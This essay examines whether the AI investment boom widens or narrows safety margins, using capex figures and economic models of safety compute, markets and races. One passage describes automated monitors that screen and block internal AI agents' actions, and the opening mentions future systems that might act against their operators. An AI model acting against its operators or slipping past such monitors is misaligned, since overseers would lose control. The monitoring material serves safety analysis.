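# AI spending and safety margins: when investment makes AI safer and when it adds risk

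## The size of the spending and the meaning of a safety margin

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) need enormous amounts of computing capacity, or compute, to train their models and run them for customers. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the effort to supply it as one of the largest peacetime industrial mobilisations ever. Over the same years, the models have become capable enough to help attackers break into computer networks, and researchers worry that later systems could help people make weapons or act against the people who run them. People disagree about whether the spending makes such outcomes more or less likely, and the dispute is hard to settle partly because they use "safety" and "overinvestment" to mean several different things.

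### The totals, and who is in them

Capital expenditure is money that a firm spends on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and the chips in them. Four American companies account for most of it: Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Analysts call them hyperscalers because of the very large scale of their data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the plans the four announce each quarter. Their plans for 2026 totalled at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion at the end of October. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same October range. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total dipped slightly after July because Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion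 when outside suppliers were late with capacity. Its finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, which also reports the cut.

Some published totals are larger, mostly because they count more companies. The rating agency Fitch includes Oracle, a database and cloud company, as the German article *KI-Anleihen* (2026) reports. Moody's, another rating agency, also includes CoreWeave, a smaller specialist in cloud computing for AI, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026). S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) leaves out CoreWeave and adds SpaceX, a rocket company that now also builds AI data centres. The research firm TrendForce adds four Chinese companies, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*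 (2026). Gartner, a technology research firm, forecasts AI infrastructure spending worldwide, as Mathur's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027* (2026) reports. The 2027 figure below for the four largest companies alone comes from the brokerage Jefferies, as reported by NDTV Profit.

| Who is in the count | 2026 | 2027 (forecast) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740 billion | over $1.04 trillion | Fitzgerald; NDTV Profit |
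| The same four and Oracle | $772 billion | about $1.13 trillion | *KI-Anleihen* |
| The same four, Oracle and CoreWeave | about $800 billion | over $1 trillion | Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος |
| The same four, Oracle and SpaceX | not given | over $1.3 trillion | S&P Global Ratings |
| The same four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | Telecompaper |
| AI infrastructure worldwide | $1.56 trillion | $2.40 trillion | Mathur |

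The 2027 figures are less certain than the 2026 ones. So far Amazon has promised only to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase, so the trillion-dollar total comes from analysts' forecasts. Fitch and Jefferies are probably both passing on the same market consensus, because the consensus estimates that Fitch cites, without Oracle, add up to $1.038 trillion for the remaining four companies, almost exactly the Jefferies number. Fitch's own expectation is lower. The S&P total is higher mostly because it includes SpaceX, which plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* (2026). Jefferies doubts that lenders will finance the whole sum, given the pullback in credit markets in the autumn of 2026.

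Dollar totals are only a rough guide to how much AI gets built. Some of the money has little to do with AI. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending, by Fitzgerald's count. Some of the growth is inflation, because memory chips have become more expensive and have pushed up the price of servers. Some of the planned spending may also be delayed, since buyers have already booked nearly all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers can supply in 2027 and 2028, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). But the totals also omit most salaries, government programmes, and about $1 trillion of data-centre leases that Moody's says the five largest firms have signed but not yet begun.

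Even so, the spending is unusually large relative to the economy. Jefferies calculates that American investment in software and information processing reached 5.35 percent of gross domestic product in September 2026. The previous high, at the end of the dot-com boom in December 2000, was 4.46 percent.

### How the money moves

Until recently the big companies could pay for data centres out of their earnings from advertising, online shopping and software. In the first nine months of 2025 the four largest took in $401.7 billion in cash from their operations and invested $257.4 billion. The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) reports that in the same months of 2026 they took in $498 billion and invested $496.7 billion. Fitzgerald puts the 2026 investment above $515 billion, at least partly because he counts equipment that the companies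 acquire through finance leases. With almost no cash left over, the companies borrow. Together with Oracle they sold about $277 billion of bonds between January and 11 November 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. They also sell shares, sign long leases, and set up joint ventures and special-purpose companies, each of which owns a project and carries its debt.

Most of that money buys chips. In the third quarter Alphabet put about 65 percent of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and 35 percent into data centres, which last between seven and forty years. The owner uses the machines for its own models or rents them to a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer spends part of the compute on training runs, the weeks or months of calculation that produce a new model, part on research, and part on answering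 customers. Customers' payments go back to the cloud company and its lenders, and a successful model makes the next loan easier to get. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of this cycle for a 100-megawatt American data centre, which is large but no longer big enough to train the most advanced models. They estimate that at full capacity it initially earns nearly $200 million a month, and that opening a year late costs about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. The three researchers stress that these estimates rest on many contestable assumptions, but the figures explain why everyone in the chain is in a hurry. Safety work uses the same compute and specialists as the developer's other work.

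### What a safety margin is

A safety margin is the distance between how people operate a system and the point at which serious harm becomes likely, given the safeguards in place. If a crane's cable snaps at 10 tonnes and its operator never lifts more than 2, the safety margin is 8 tonnes. Rust narrows the margin even if nobody lifts anything heavier. The margin can also narrow when the equipment improves. If the owner buys a cable that holds 12 tonnes and starts lifting 9-tonne loads with it, the margin falls to 3 tonnes.

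No one can test AI to its breaking point the way an engineer tests a cable, by pulling on one until it snaps. Some of the harms have never happened, nobody would want to cause them as a test, and each new model would need a new test. Writers on the subject therefore use one of two substitutes for a measured breaking point.

Theoretical work uses the probability of disaster as a stand-in for the safety margin, and a lower probability counts as a wider margin. An economist assumes how that probability depends on, for example, a developer's safety effort and speed, then works out how it changes when capital gets cheaper. This makes cause and effect clear, but the answer can only be as good as the assumed relationship.

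People who work inside or alongside the companies look instead at whether testing, security and oversight keep up with the models' capabilities. They check whether testers learn what a model can do before customers get it, whether thieves could copy it, and whether anyone would notice and stop it if it misbehaved. Outsiders can observe the state of some of these safeguards, but good safeguards against known dangers may do nothing about an unknown one.

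Neither stand-in is the same as a safety budget, though people often treat them that way in public debate. The table uses an invented developer whose total spending triples in a year. "Safety work needed" is the amount of testing, security and oversight that would keep serious harm unlikely for the models the developer has by then.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $1,000 million | $3,000 million |
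| Spent on safety work | $50 million | $90 million |
| Safety share of the total | 5% | 3% |
| Safety work needed | $60 million | $180 million |
| Part of the need that is met | 83% | 50% |

The company can truthfully cite an 80 percent rise in its safety budget, and its critics a drop in the safety share from 5 to 3 percent. The margin has shrunk, but readers can't tell that from either figure, because it also depends on the need for safety spending, shown in the fourth row. If the need had risen only to $80 million, the same $90 million would have covered it with $10 million to spare, and the margin would have grown while the share fell. This can happen when a firm triples its data centres to serve the same model to more people, which gives criminals more chances to misuse the model but does not triple what testers have to find out about it. A rising share doesn't guarantee that the need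 will be met either. If the company had spent 7 percent on safety in the second year, or $210 million, and its new models had needed $420 million, half of the need would still have gone unmet.

No company can find the fourth row's figure in its accounts. The row also overstates how much the problem depends on money, because some safety work takes a fixed amount of calendar time. Spending more would not let a developer that releases a new model every four months finish a nine-month study of each one before release.

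### Three meanings of overinvestment

Overinvestment is spending beyond what is worthwhile, which depends on the standard used. By the financial standard, a company overinvests if its assets will earn less than the cost of capital. By the social standard, spending is excessive if its benefit to everyone is smaller than its cost plus the risk to people who never agreed to it. People who worry about AI often use a third standard, by which spending is excessive if it raises capability faster than safety work can keep up, regardless of its effect on profits.

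A boom can fail one of these tests and pass the others. Suppose firms put $100 billion into data centres and earn back only $70 billion, while their customers get $50 billion more in value than they pay for. Investors lose $30 billion, but the world as a whole gains $20 billion. If the machines run only older models that testers know well, safety work has not fallen behind either. In this case, the overinvestment is only financial.

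Suppose instead that the firms earn $130 billion and customers gain the same $50 billion, but the new models bring a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs outsiders $10 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion. Investors make $30 billion and would invest again, although society as a whole is $20 billion worse off. If the chance of an accident were half as large, society would gain $30 billion. Even then, the spending may have outrun safety work. If another year of testing would have cut the chance to a tenth of a percent, a slower boom might have been better, even though the fast one was worth having. Spending can also fail the social standard while meeting the safety standard. Five companies that each pay to build much the same model waste a lot of money, but their safety work can still keep up.

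Investor surveys are relevant only to the financial standard. Futurism reported that 35 percent of the 162 fund managers Bank of America polled in February 2026 said companies were overinvesting in capital expenditure, the highest share in about 20 years of results. A quarter named an AI bubble as the largest risk, and 30 percent considered AI spending the most likely source of a credit crisis. However, 35 percent is a minority, and the overinvestment question was about companies in general. The answers are not evidence about safety, because a manager who expects poor returns has reason to answer the same way whether the models are dangerous or harmless.

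Other financial analysts are calmer. HSBC expects hyperscalers' sales to grow faster than their capital expenditure in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Cloud Revenue Expected to Outpace Capex Growth in 2027 Says HSBC Report* (2026). That is a demanding forecast, because the consensus figures for the five largest companies imply that their capital expenditure will rise by about 46 percent. In the year to the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue grew by 103 percent, but Amazon's grew by 39 percent and Meta's total revenue by 26 percent, so HSBC's forecast is more plausible for some cloud divisions than for whole companies. S&P Global Ratings does not expect the six companies it follows to recover from negative free cash flow (what remains of operating cash after investment) before 2029. The investment could still prove good after a long wait for returns, so the financial question remains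 open.

### The two views

People who think the boom makes AI safer point out that safety work is expensive. To find out how a powerful model fails, researchers need access to one, as well as chips, electricity and specialists whom rival employers also want. It also costs a great deal to keep a foreign intelligence service out of a data centre. A company with money in the bank can hold back a model that worries its testers, while one close to bankruptcy may feel it has to sell it. Customers also push companies to make their models safer, because a bank or a hospital has little use for a system it cannot trust. On this view, if investors withdrew, the technology would still arrive, perhaps from less careful developers, and fewer people would understand it.

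Their opponents argue that investors are paying for more capable models and the capacity to sell them, and that each company's spending gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Lenders expect payment on fixed dates, so an extra month of testing delays the revenue meant to repay them. As costs rise, fewer companies can afford to compete, and one company's mistake reaches more people. A crash would not undo the harm, since a firm that has to save money can easily cut safety staff, who bring in no sales, and a public angry about accidents or electricity prices may not distinguish between careful developers and careless ones. People who hold this view can grant that safety budgets are larger than ever, but they argue that the need for safety work grows faster than the budgets do, and that past a certain speed of development, no amount of money can make up for the lack of time.

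## How investment builds safety capacity, and how much of it reaches safety work

The argument that the AI investment boom improves safety holds only if enough of the money reaches safety work and developers have a reason to spend it there, such as customers who pay more for a model that fails less often.

### What the money buys

Safety work takes compute. Testers run a model through thousands of difficult tasks to learn whether it could help someone make a weapon, and researchers train altered copies of a model and compare them to learn why it misbehaves. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) sorts a developer's compute into three uses: capability research, which makes models stronger; safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm; and service to customers. A chip can serve only one use at a time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models,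 describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in the registration statement it filed with US securities regulators in October 2026. New money enlarges the pool, and managers decide how much of the increase goes to safety researchers.

Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled in a year, from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026, Gan reports, citing the filing. If safety researchers had kept a constant share of that spending, their compute budget would have quadrupled too.

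Money also pays for the models that safety researchers study. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found a dangerous number of previously unknown security flaws in software, and held the model back from public release. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, cites the episode as proof that such risks are no longer hypothetical. Testers with only older models could not have observed the risk in Mythos. But training the model also created the danger, so the safety case for funding such models is strongest where a rival would have built a similar one anyway.

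AI models can also be used for safety work. Defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). That is the company's own count, and the flaws still have to be repaired after they are found. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little help) do research and engineering inside Anthropic at any one time. An automated monitor screens their actions before they take effect. In August 2026 it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. No human team could read that much, so the developer has to pay for automated monitoring. The figures don't measure how many harmful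 actions both systems missed.

A developer can buy chips faster than it can find experienced safety researchers. If every developer doubles its safety payroll in the same year and the number of specialists grows by only a tenth, most of the extra money goes into higher salaries. Anthropic says some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Higher salaries eventually attract newcomers, so the shortage mostly delays the benefit of the extra money. AI agents could take over some of the research sooner, but someone has to be able to tell whether their results are right.

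### What customers will pay for

A developer has a commercial reason to spend on safety if its customers will pay for the result. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to work out when they will. The paper considers one developer that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot saves the agencies money but sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. When that happens, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, but the developer loses nothing directly.

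Events happen in a fixed order. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency negotiates an access fee with the developer, then decides how much safety training to add with its own data. Finally the agencies decide how much to sell, and prices follow from the total. An agency's cost per unit sold is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents before anyone adds safety training. The agency has k training examples of its own, and the developer has n. The exponent β measures how fast accidents become rarer as examples are added, and the exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general examples suit a travel agency less well than its own. If both exponents were one half, 10,000 of the developer's examples would help the agency as much as 100 of its own, and would cut the accident cost to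 a tenth of b. Adding 300 of the agency's own examples would then halve that cost.

Each agency's target is the number of training examples at which one more would cost as much as it saves. The agency adds only the examples needed to reach that target after counting the developer's. Extra safety training by the developer therefore replaces the agencies' own work at first. The total rises only when the developer exceeds the target by itself, which it may well do if it has many customers, because its training benefits all of them at once.

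The developer recovers part of the benefit through the access fee. It and the agency split what the agency gains from using the model, after accident costs and the agency's own safety spending. Suppose, ignoring competition among customers, that a safety project would cost the developer $1 million and save each of ten customers $200,000. A developer that can claim 40 percent of its customers' gains would collect only $800,000, so it drops the project, even though developer and customers together would have been $1 million better off. The customers as a group would be willing to cover the shortfall, but each negotiates alone. A developer that can claim 60 percent would collect $1.2 million and go ahead. Flat subscriptions help a little. Charging for each piece of text raises a customer's cost of every sale, which leaves the developer less to gain from safety, and Tsoy finds that developers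 invest more under subscriptions.

Competition among the customers raises their own safety spending. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. It counts that business as a gain, although the agencies as a group gain much less. Under Tsoy's formulas, with five firms, fairly similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β at one half, each firm's target is about 76 percent above the level that would maximise the industry's profit, but still slightly below the best level once consumers' gains are counted too. More rivals do not always mean more safety, because each new competitor also reduces what the others earn from a sale, and a firm's own target falls as the number of firms grows.

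| Measure | Effect on safety training | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the customers' products | Raises the total if the standard exceeds the firms' own target | Firms may stop using the model |
| Audit that holds the developer to a minimum | Developer does more and customers may do less, but the total does not fall | Developer may leave the market |
| Higher fines for accidents | Raises the total, because each accident costs more | Lower profits, slower adoption |
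| Subsidy for safety training | Raises the total if the right party receives it | Needs public money |

Whether a subsidy should go to the developer or its customers depends on who does the last of the safety training. While customers still add to the developer's training, only a subsidy to them raises the total, because a subsidy to the developer mostly changes who does the work. Once the developer does all the training, only a subsidy to the developer raises the total. A mild audit may likewise only shift work from many customers to one developer, which costs less but doesn't change how safe the product is.

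Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce these measures perfectly. Weak safety rules backfired in an earlier analysis by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, which had one developer and one customer. Tsoy attributes that result to their simpler cost formula and the lack of competition and bargaining, so predictions about weak rules depend a good deal on the economic model's assumptions.

This applies only to harm that costs a customer money. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the travel agency that rents the same model loses nothing. The damage isn't included in b, and the developer doesn't bear it through access fees. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk for a related reason, since the formula describes small, frequent errors that become rarer with more training data. Governments could use fines or liability to include some of this damage in b, but a large enough disaster would cost more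 than any company could pay.

### Which customers ask for safety

Customers also differ in how much they care about safety. Gertz and Kilcrease, who wrote the CNAS paper after dozens of interviews with companies, investors, officials and researchers, distinguish four ways a developer can make money: selling to governments, selling to businesses, selling to consumers, and using its AI internally. Governments and businesses tend to avoid risk, so their wishes are closer to the public interest. Consumers often can't judge how safe a product is, and much of the risk they take falls on other people. A company that uses its AI internally, for example to target advertisements better, profits indirectly. Outsiders see the least of this internal use, and Gertz and Kilcrease expect governments to have trouble managing the dangers of misuse or misbehaviour there.

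Their paper describes possibilities and doesn't claim to measure them. But it suggests that demand for safety depends on which market grows fastest. Internal use already takes a large share of compute. By Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts, paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, and the rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Business customers may insist on a reliable product, but they have little say over an experimental model that the company runs internally months before they can buy it. Gertz and Kilcrease recommend that companies report severe internal risks to the government. They also recommend clearer liability, insurance, and safety conditions when governments buy AI.

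### The share that reaches safety work

Anthropic has published figures showing that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*). For research that AI carried out itself, the share was about 12 percent. If the total includes that research, safety's share of the remaining computing power was below 6 percent.

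Anthropic classed compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, so the result is cautious in that respect. The number is otherwise weak, because it covers only the week of 13 to 20 July and, according to Gan, rests on labels that staff assigned as best they could. It also leaves out salaries, and its denominator is research compute, which excludes the compute that customers use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the allocation of compute as one of three indicators that outsiders should be able to follow, and the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor them from inside.

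Gan cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that proportion and the 6 percent both held through the second quarter of 2026, safety research used roughly $200 million of compute in that quarter, or 3.6 percent of the total. Even if all the compute had gone to research, the figure would have been about $330 million. With the same 60 and 6 percent, it would have been $50 million a year earlier. Safety compute may therefore have grown very fast while remaining a small part of the company's spending.

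Comparable figures from other developers are hard to find. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI far more capable than people. The promised amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's compute had doubled every six months, that amount would have been 1.25 percent of the total two years later. The institute estimates that research and development as a whole made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, but it doesn't separate out safety. Business Today reports that Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar numbers but acknowledges that developers have no shared method for calculating them.

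In a 2024 *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The 6 percent figure isn't directly comparable with that target, because budgets include salaries and their category is broader, but only a very large correction would close the gap.

### How much would be worth spending

Economists can also ask how much spending the danger would justify. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI and compares the cost of precautions with the value of the lives they might save. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of gross domestic product (GDP) per head. Jones also notes that Americans gave up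 nearly 4 percent of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

The danger in his analysis comes once, at the end of a period of years, and people can spend money beforehand to reduce it. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the probability of extinction, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent. With deliberately low values of 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

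In the full calculation, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk ten years away and gives no weight to future generations. He also assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

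| Change from the main case | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, counts too | 29.5% |

The best amount to spend on reducing AI risk is sometimes zero. Jones multiplies three numbers: the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and what people would pay to be rid of that risk, in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, even the first dollar does too little good to be worth spending. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It falls to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, and to 0.6 if money can remove only a tenth of the risk or if spending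 is a fifth as effective as Jones assumes.

Because nobody knows the true values, Jones drew them at random 10 million times, with the risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP was worthwhile in 65 percent of the draws, and spending nothing was best in 33 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. When he let the risk go up to 10 percent, spending nothing was best in about 13 percent of the draws.

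One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year. If ten developers each spent as much on safety compute as Anthropic is roughly estimated to spend, the total would be about $8 billion, less than 3 percent of that amount. Salaries, security and government programmes would add to the total, but they would have to be enormous to close the gap. The comparison is of little use in judging whether anyone could spend $290 billion well. Jones chose his range for effectiveness without data on what safety work achieves, and his equations don't limit the number of competent researchers available to hire or account for safety work that speeds up the dangerous technology. His result is good evidence that current spending is low if safety spending is effective.

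### Who gives up the compute, and when

Gan asks whether a developer that accepts the case for more safety research should take the compute from customers or from capability research. He models one developer during a dangerous period, from when AI can automate programming to when it is better than top human experts. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, with 50 percent of compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to serving customers. A regulator tries to minimize the probability of catastrophe without reducing service to customers by more than a set amount or delaying any milestone by more than a year. The starting probability of catastrophe, 75 percent, comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats it as the upper end of a range, also gives the main results for 25 percent, and presents neither figure as an estimate.

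Moving compute from capability research to safety research delays new capabilities, while moving it from customers does not. The delay lets safety researchers learn more before each new capability arrives, but people also live longer with each dangerous model. In Gan's main case, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure, so a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces the total hazard (the chance of catastrophe per month, added up over the period) by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers. The delay also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when it finishes.

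The cheaper source of compute therefore depends on whether those chips can serve customers at once. If so, delay is expensive, and customers should give up the compute. Otherwise, delay costs little, and capability research should contribute too. The answer changes at the point where customers would get 63.5 percent of compute after the finish.

The best source of extra safety compute also depends on how much compute capability research uses at the start. The larger its share, the less it slows when it loses one percentage point. Above a share of 64 percent, with the other assumptions unchanged, the extra safety compute should come from capability research however the chips are used later. Gan concludes that this applies to Anthropic, because its 2026 accounts show 73 percent of compute going to uses other than serving paying customers. That conclusion is uncertain because the 73 percent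 includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent. At OpenAI, where the research share was an estimated half or so in 2025, the best source would depend on how the chips are used later.

The results are clearer on timing. The table shows the outcomes when customers fund all the extra safety work and lose 11.5 percent of their service over the period.

| Rule | Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
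|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant increase | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| One change of shares | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% halfway | 51.0% |

Customers lose the same amount of service under all three safer rules, so the difference between 57.7 and 51.0 percent comes from timing alone. Knowledge gained early provides protection for the rest of the period, and customers lose less by giving up a chip early because the models are weaker then. The twelve-stage rule lowers a starting risk of 25 percent to about 14 percent.

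This advice is in some tension with the argument that researchers need frontier models to study. If they learn much more from later models, early spending achieves less. Gan tested a case in which a month of safety work achieves three times as much by the end of the period, and found that safety's share relative to customers' should still decline. The order would reverse only if the increase were more than about 3.2-fold, which is not far from what he tested.

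Safety work can also make models more capable. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably makes it more useful. Gan includes cases in which a unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research does. Under a constant increase in safety work, this raises the probability of catastrophe only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. Not knowing about the side effect in advance does more harm. A regulator who knew about it would see that customers lose less to safety work than expected and could increase that work, lowering the risk by another 5.4 points. But the calculation uses a deadline in place of a competitor, so it can't show what happens when the side effect also makes a rival hurry.

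More compute cannot fully replace time. Gan assumes that researchers gain half of all safety learning by observing models in use, which needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half has diminishing returns. Doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. A twelve-month pause at the start, with safety work continuing at its usual share, would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, more than any rule in the table. But Gan built this figure into the model by adjusting the productivity of safety research to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project.

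A growing AI budget may or may not make AI safer if safety's share of it stays constant. In Gan's main case, learning depends on safety's share of compute, so a developer that quadruples its data centres and keeps the share at 5 percent learns no faster than before. In his alternative case, the compute-dependent half of learning grows with the square root of the developer's total compute. The risk at full speed is then 59 percent instead of 75 percent, with safety's share unchanged. Nobody has yet measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

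## When cheaper capital and compute raise or lower safety

Gan's regulator divides a single developer's compute. In practice, several developers each divide their own while watching the others, and cheaper capital changes how much compute they buy and what they use it for. Whether this makes AI safer depends on how quickly safety gets harder as models improve and how many firms are competing.

Cheaper capital affects safety partly by lowering the cost of compute. Servers that cost $60 million and last six years lose $10 million of value a year. At 10 percent interest, financing them costs another $6 million in the first year. At 5 percent, financing costs $3 million, so the first-year cost of the compute falls from $16 million to $13 million, or by about a fifth.

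### A race with a price for compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, analyse a race in which each developer buys compute and splits it between making its system perform better and making it safer. Two formulas turn the compute into results:

p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The system's performance |
| s | The odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster |
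| Xp, Xs | Compute used for performance and for safety |
| B, A | How productive that compute is in each use |
| β | Percentage rise in performance from 1 percent more performance compute |
| α | Percentage rise in the odds from 1 percent more safety compute, at unchanged performance |
| θ | Percentage fall in the odds when performance rises by 1 percent, at unchanged safety compute |

If s is 9, the developer's odds of avoiding disaster are 9 to 1, and the probability is s / (1 + s), or 90 percent. If θ is 1, a system that performs twice as well has half the odds, 4.5 to 1, unless the developer adds safety compute. A negative θ would mean that better systems are also easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues suggest self-driving cars as an example, because few people would buy one that wasn't both capable and safe.

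A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. If two developers have performance levels of 6 and 4, the stronger one wins with a probability of 60 percent. Its expected payoff is

σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (Xs + Xp)

Here σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, q is the developer's chance of winning, d is the loss each developer suffers in a disaster, and r is the price of a unit of compute. In the main version, every developer can cause a disaster independently, so if two developers each have a 90 percent chance of avoiding one, there is an 81 percent chance that both will. In an alternative version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

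Jensen and colleagues set the value of the prize at 1, so r is the price of compute relative to the prize. An investment boom can therefore lower r by making compute cheaper or by making the prize larger. If investors expect a market four times as large, developers respond as if compute were a quarter of the price, provided the cost of a disaster also quadruples.

The first result follows from putting the performance formula into the safety formula:

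s = (A / B^θ) × Xs^α × Xp^(−θβ)

Suppose a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c. The extra safety compute multiplies the odds by c^α, while the extra performance multiplies them by c^(−θβ). Together they multiply the odds by c^(α−θβ). With c above 1, the odds fall if θβ is larger than α. Among identical developers, cheaper compute therefore lowers safety exactly when θ is greater than α/β. (One sentence in the paper's introduction gives this condition the wrong way round, but the formal claim and its derivation agree.)

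If α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is at θ = 1. A hypothetical developer starts with odds of 9 to 1 and quadruples both kinds of compute, as Anthropic did with its quarterly compute spending in a year. This doubles performance. If performance had stayed the same, the extra safety compute would have doubled the odds to 18 to 1.

With θ at 0.5, doubling performance multiplies the odds by about 0.71, which leaves them at 12.7 to 1, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 90 to about 93 percent. With θ at 1.5, doubling performance multiplies the odds by about 0.35, which leaves them at 6.4 to 1, and the chance falls to about 86 percent even though the developer has four times as much safety compute as before. Cheaper credit alone would have a much smaller effect. If the price fell by a fifth, as in the server example, and the developer used the saving to buy more of both, the 90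 percent would rise or fall by only about half a percentage point, depending on θ.

### How developers change the mix

Those figures apply when both inputs grow in fixed proportion, but competing developers have no reason to keep that proportion. In the full model, each developer picks the amounts that are best for it given the others' choices, and the game is in equilibrium when no developer wants to change. Jensen and colleagues found no general formula for the equilibrium. They solved the game by computer at many parameter values, and they call their claims robust observations rather than mathematical results.

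For two identical developers whose only loss from a disaster is the prize itself, the payoff formula gives a simple rule for the mix:

Xp / Xs = (β/α) × ((1 + s)/2 − θ)

The safer the developers already are, the less they gain from another unit of safety compute, and the more of their compute they put into performance. The table applies this rule to the same example, with the price of compute falling to a quarter of its original level.

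| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding disaster at the start | 90% | 90% |
| After quadrupling both inputs | 92.7% | 86.4% |
| In equilibrium, after the price falls to a quarter | 92.0% | 88.2% |
| Safety's share of compute, before and after | 18%, then 15% | 22%, then 27% |

Safety changes in the same direction as in the simple calculation, but developers offset some of the change. When extra compute makes safety easier, they use part of the benefit to increase performance. When it makes safety harder, they shift compute into safety, but not enough to get back to 90 percent.

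The last row gives another reason not to judge developers by the share of compute they devote to safety. That share falls in the case where AI becomes safer and rises in the case where it becomes more dangerous.

This result applies when the price falls for every developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a subsidy to a single developer can have quite different effects, depending on its size and who receives it.

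### Where the safety tax peaks

The safety tax is the extra cost or delay of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. The same formulas show how it changes as systems improve. Suppose a developer starts with 80 units of performance compute and 20 units of safety compute, and wants to keep its odds where they are while it quadruples the 80 units to 320. With α and β at 0.5, it needs

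- 40 units of safety compute if θ is 0.5, or 11 percent of the total
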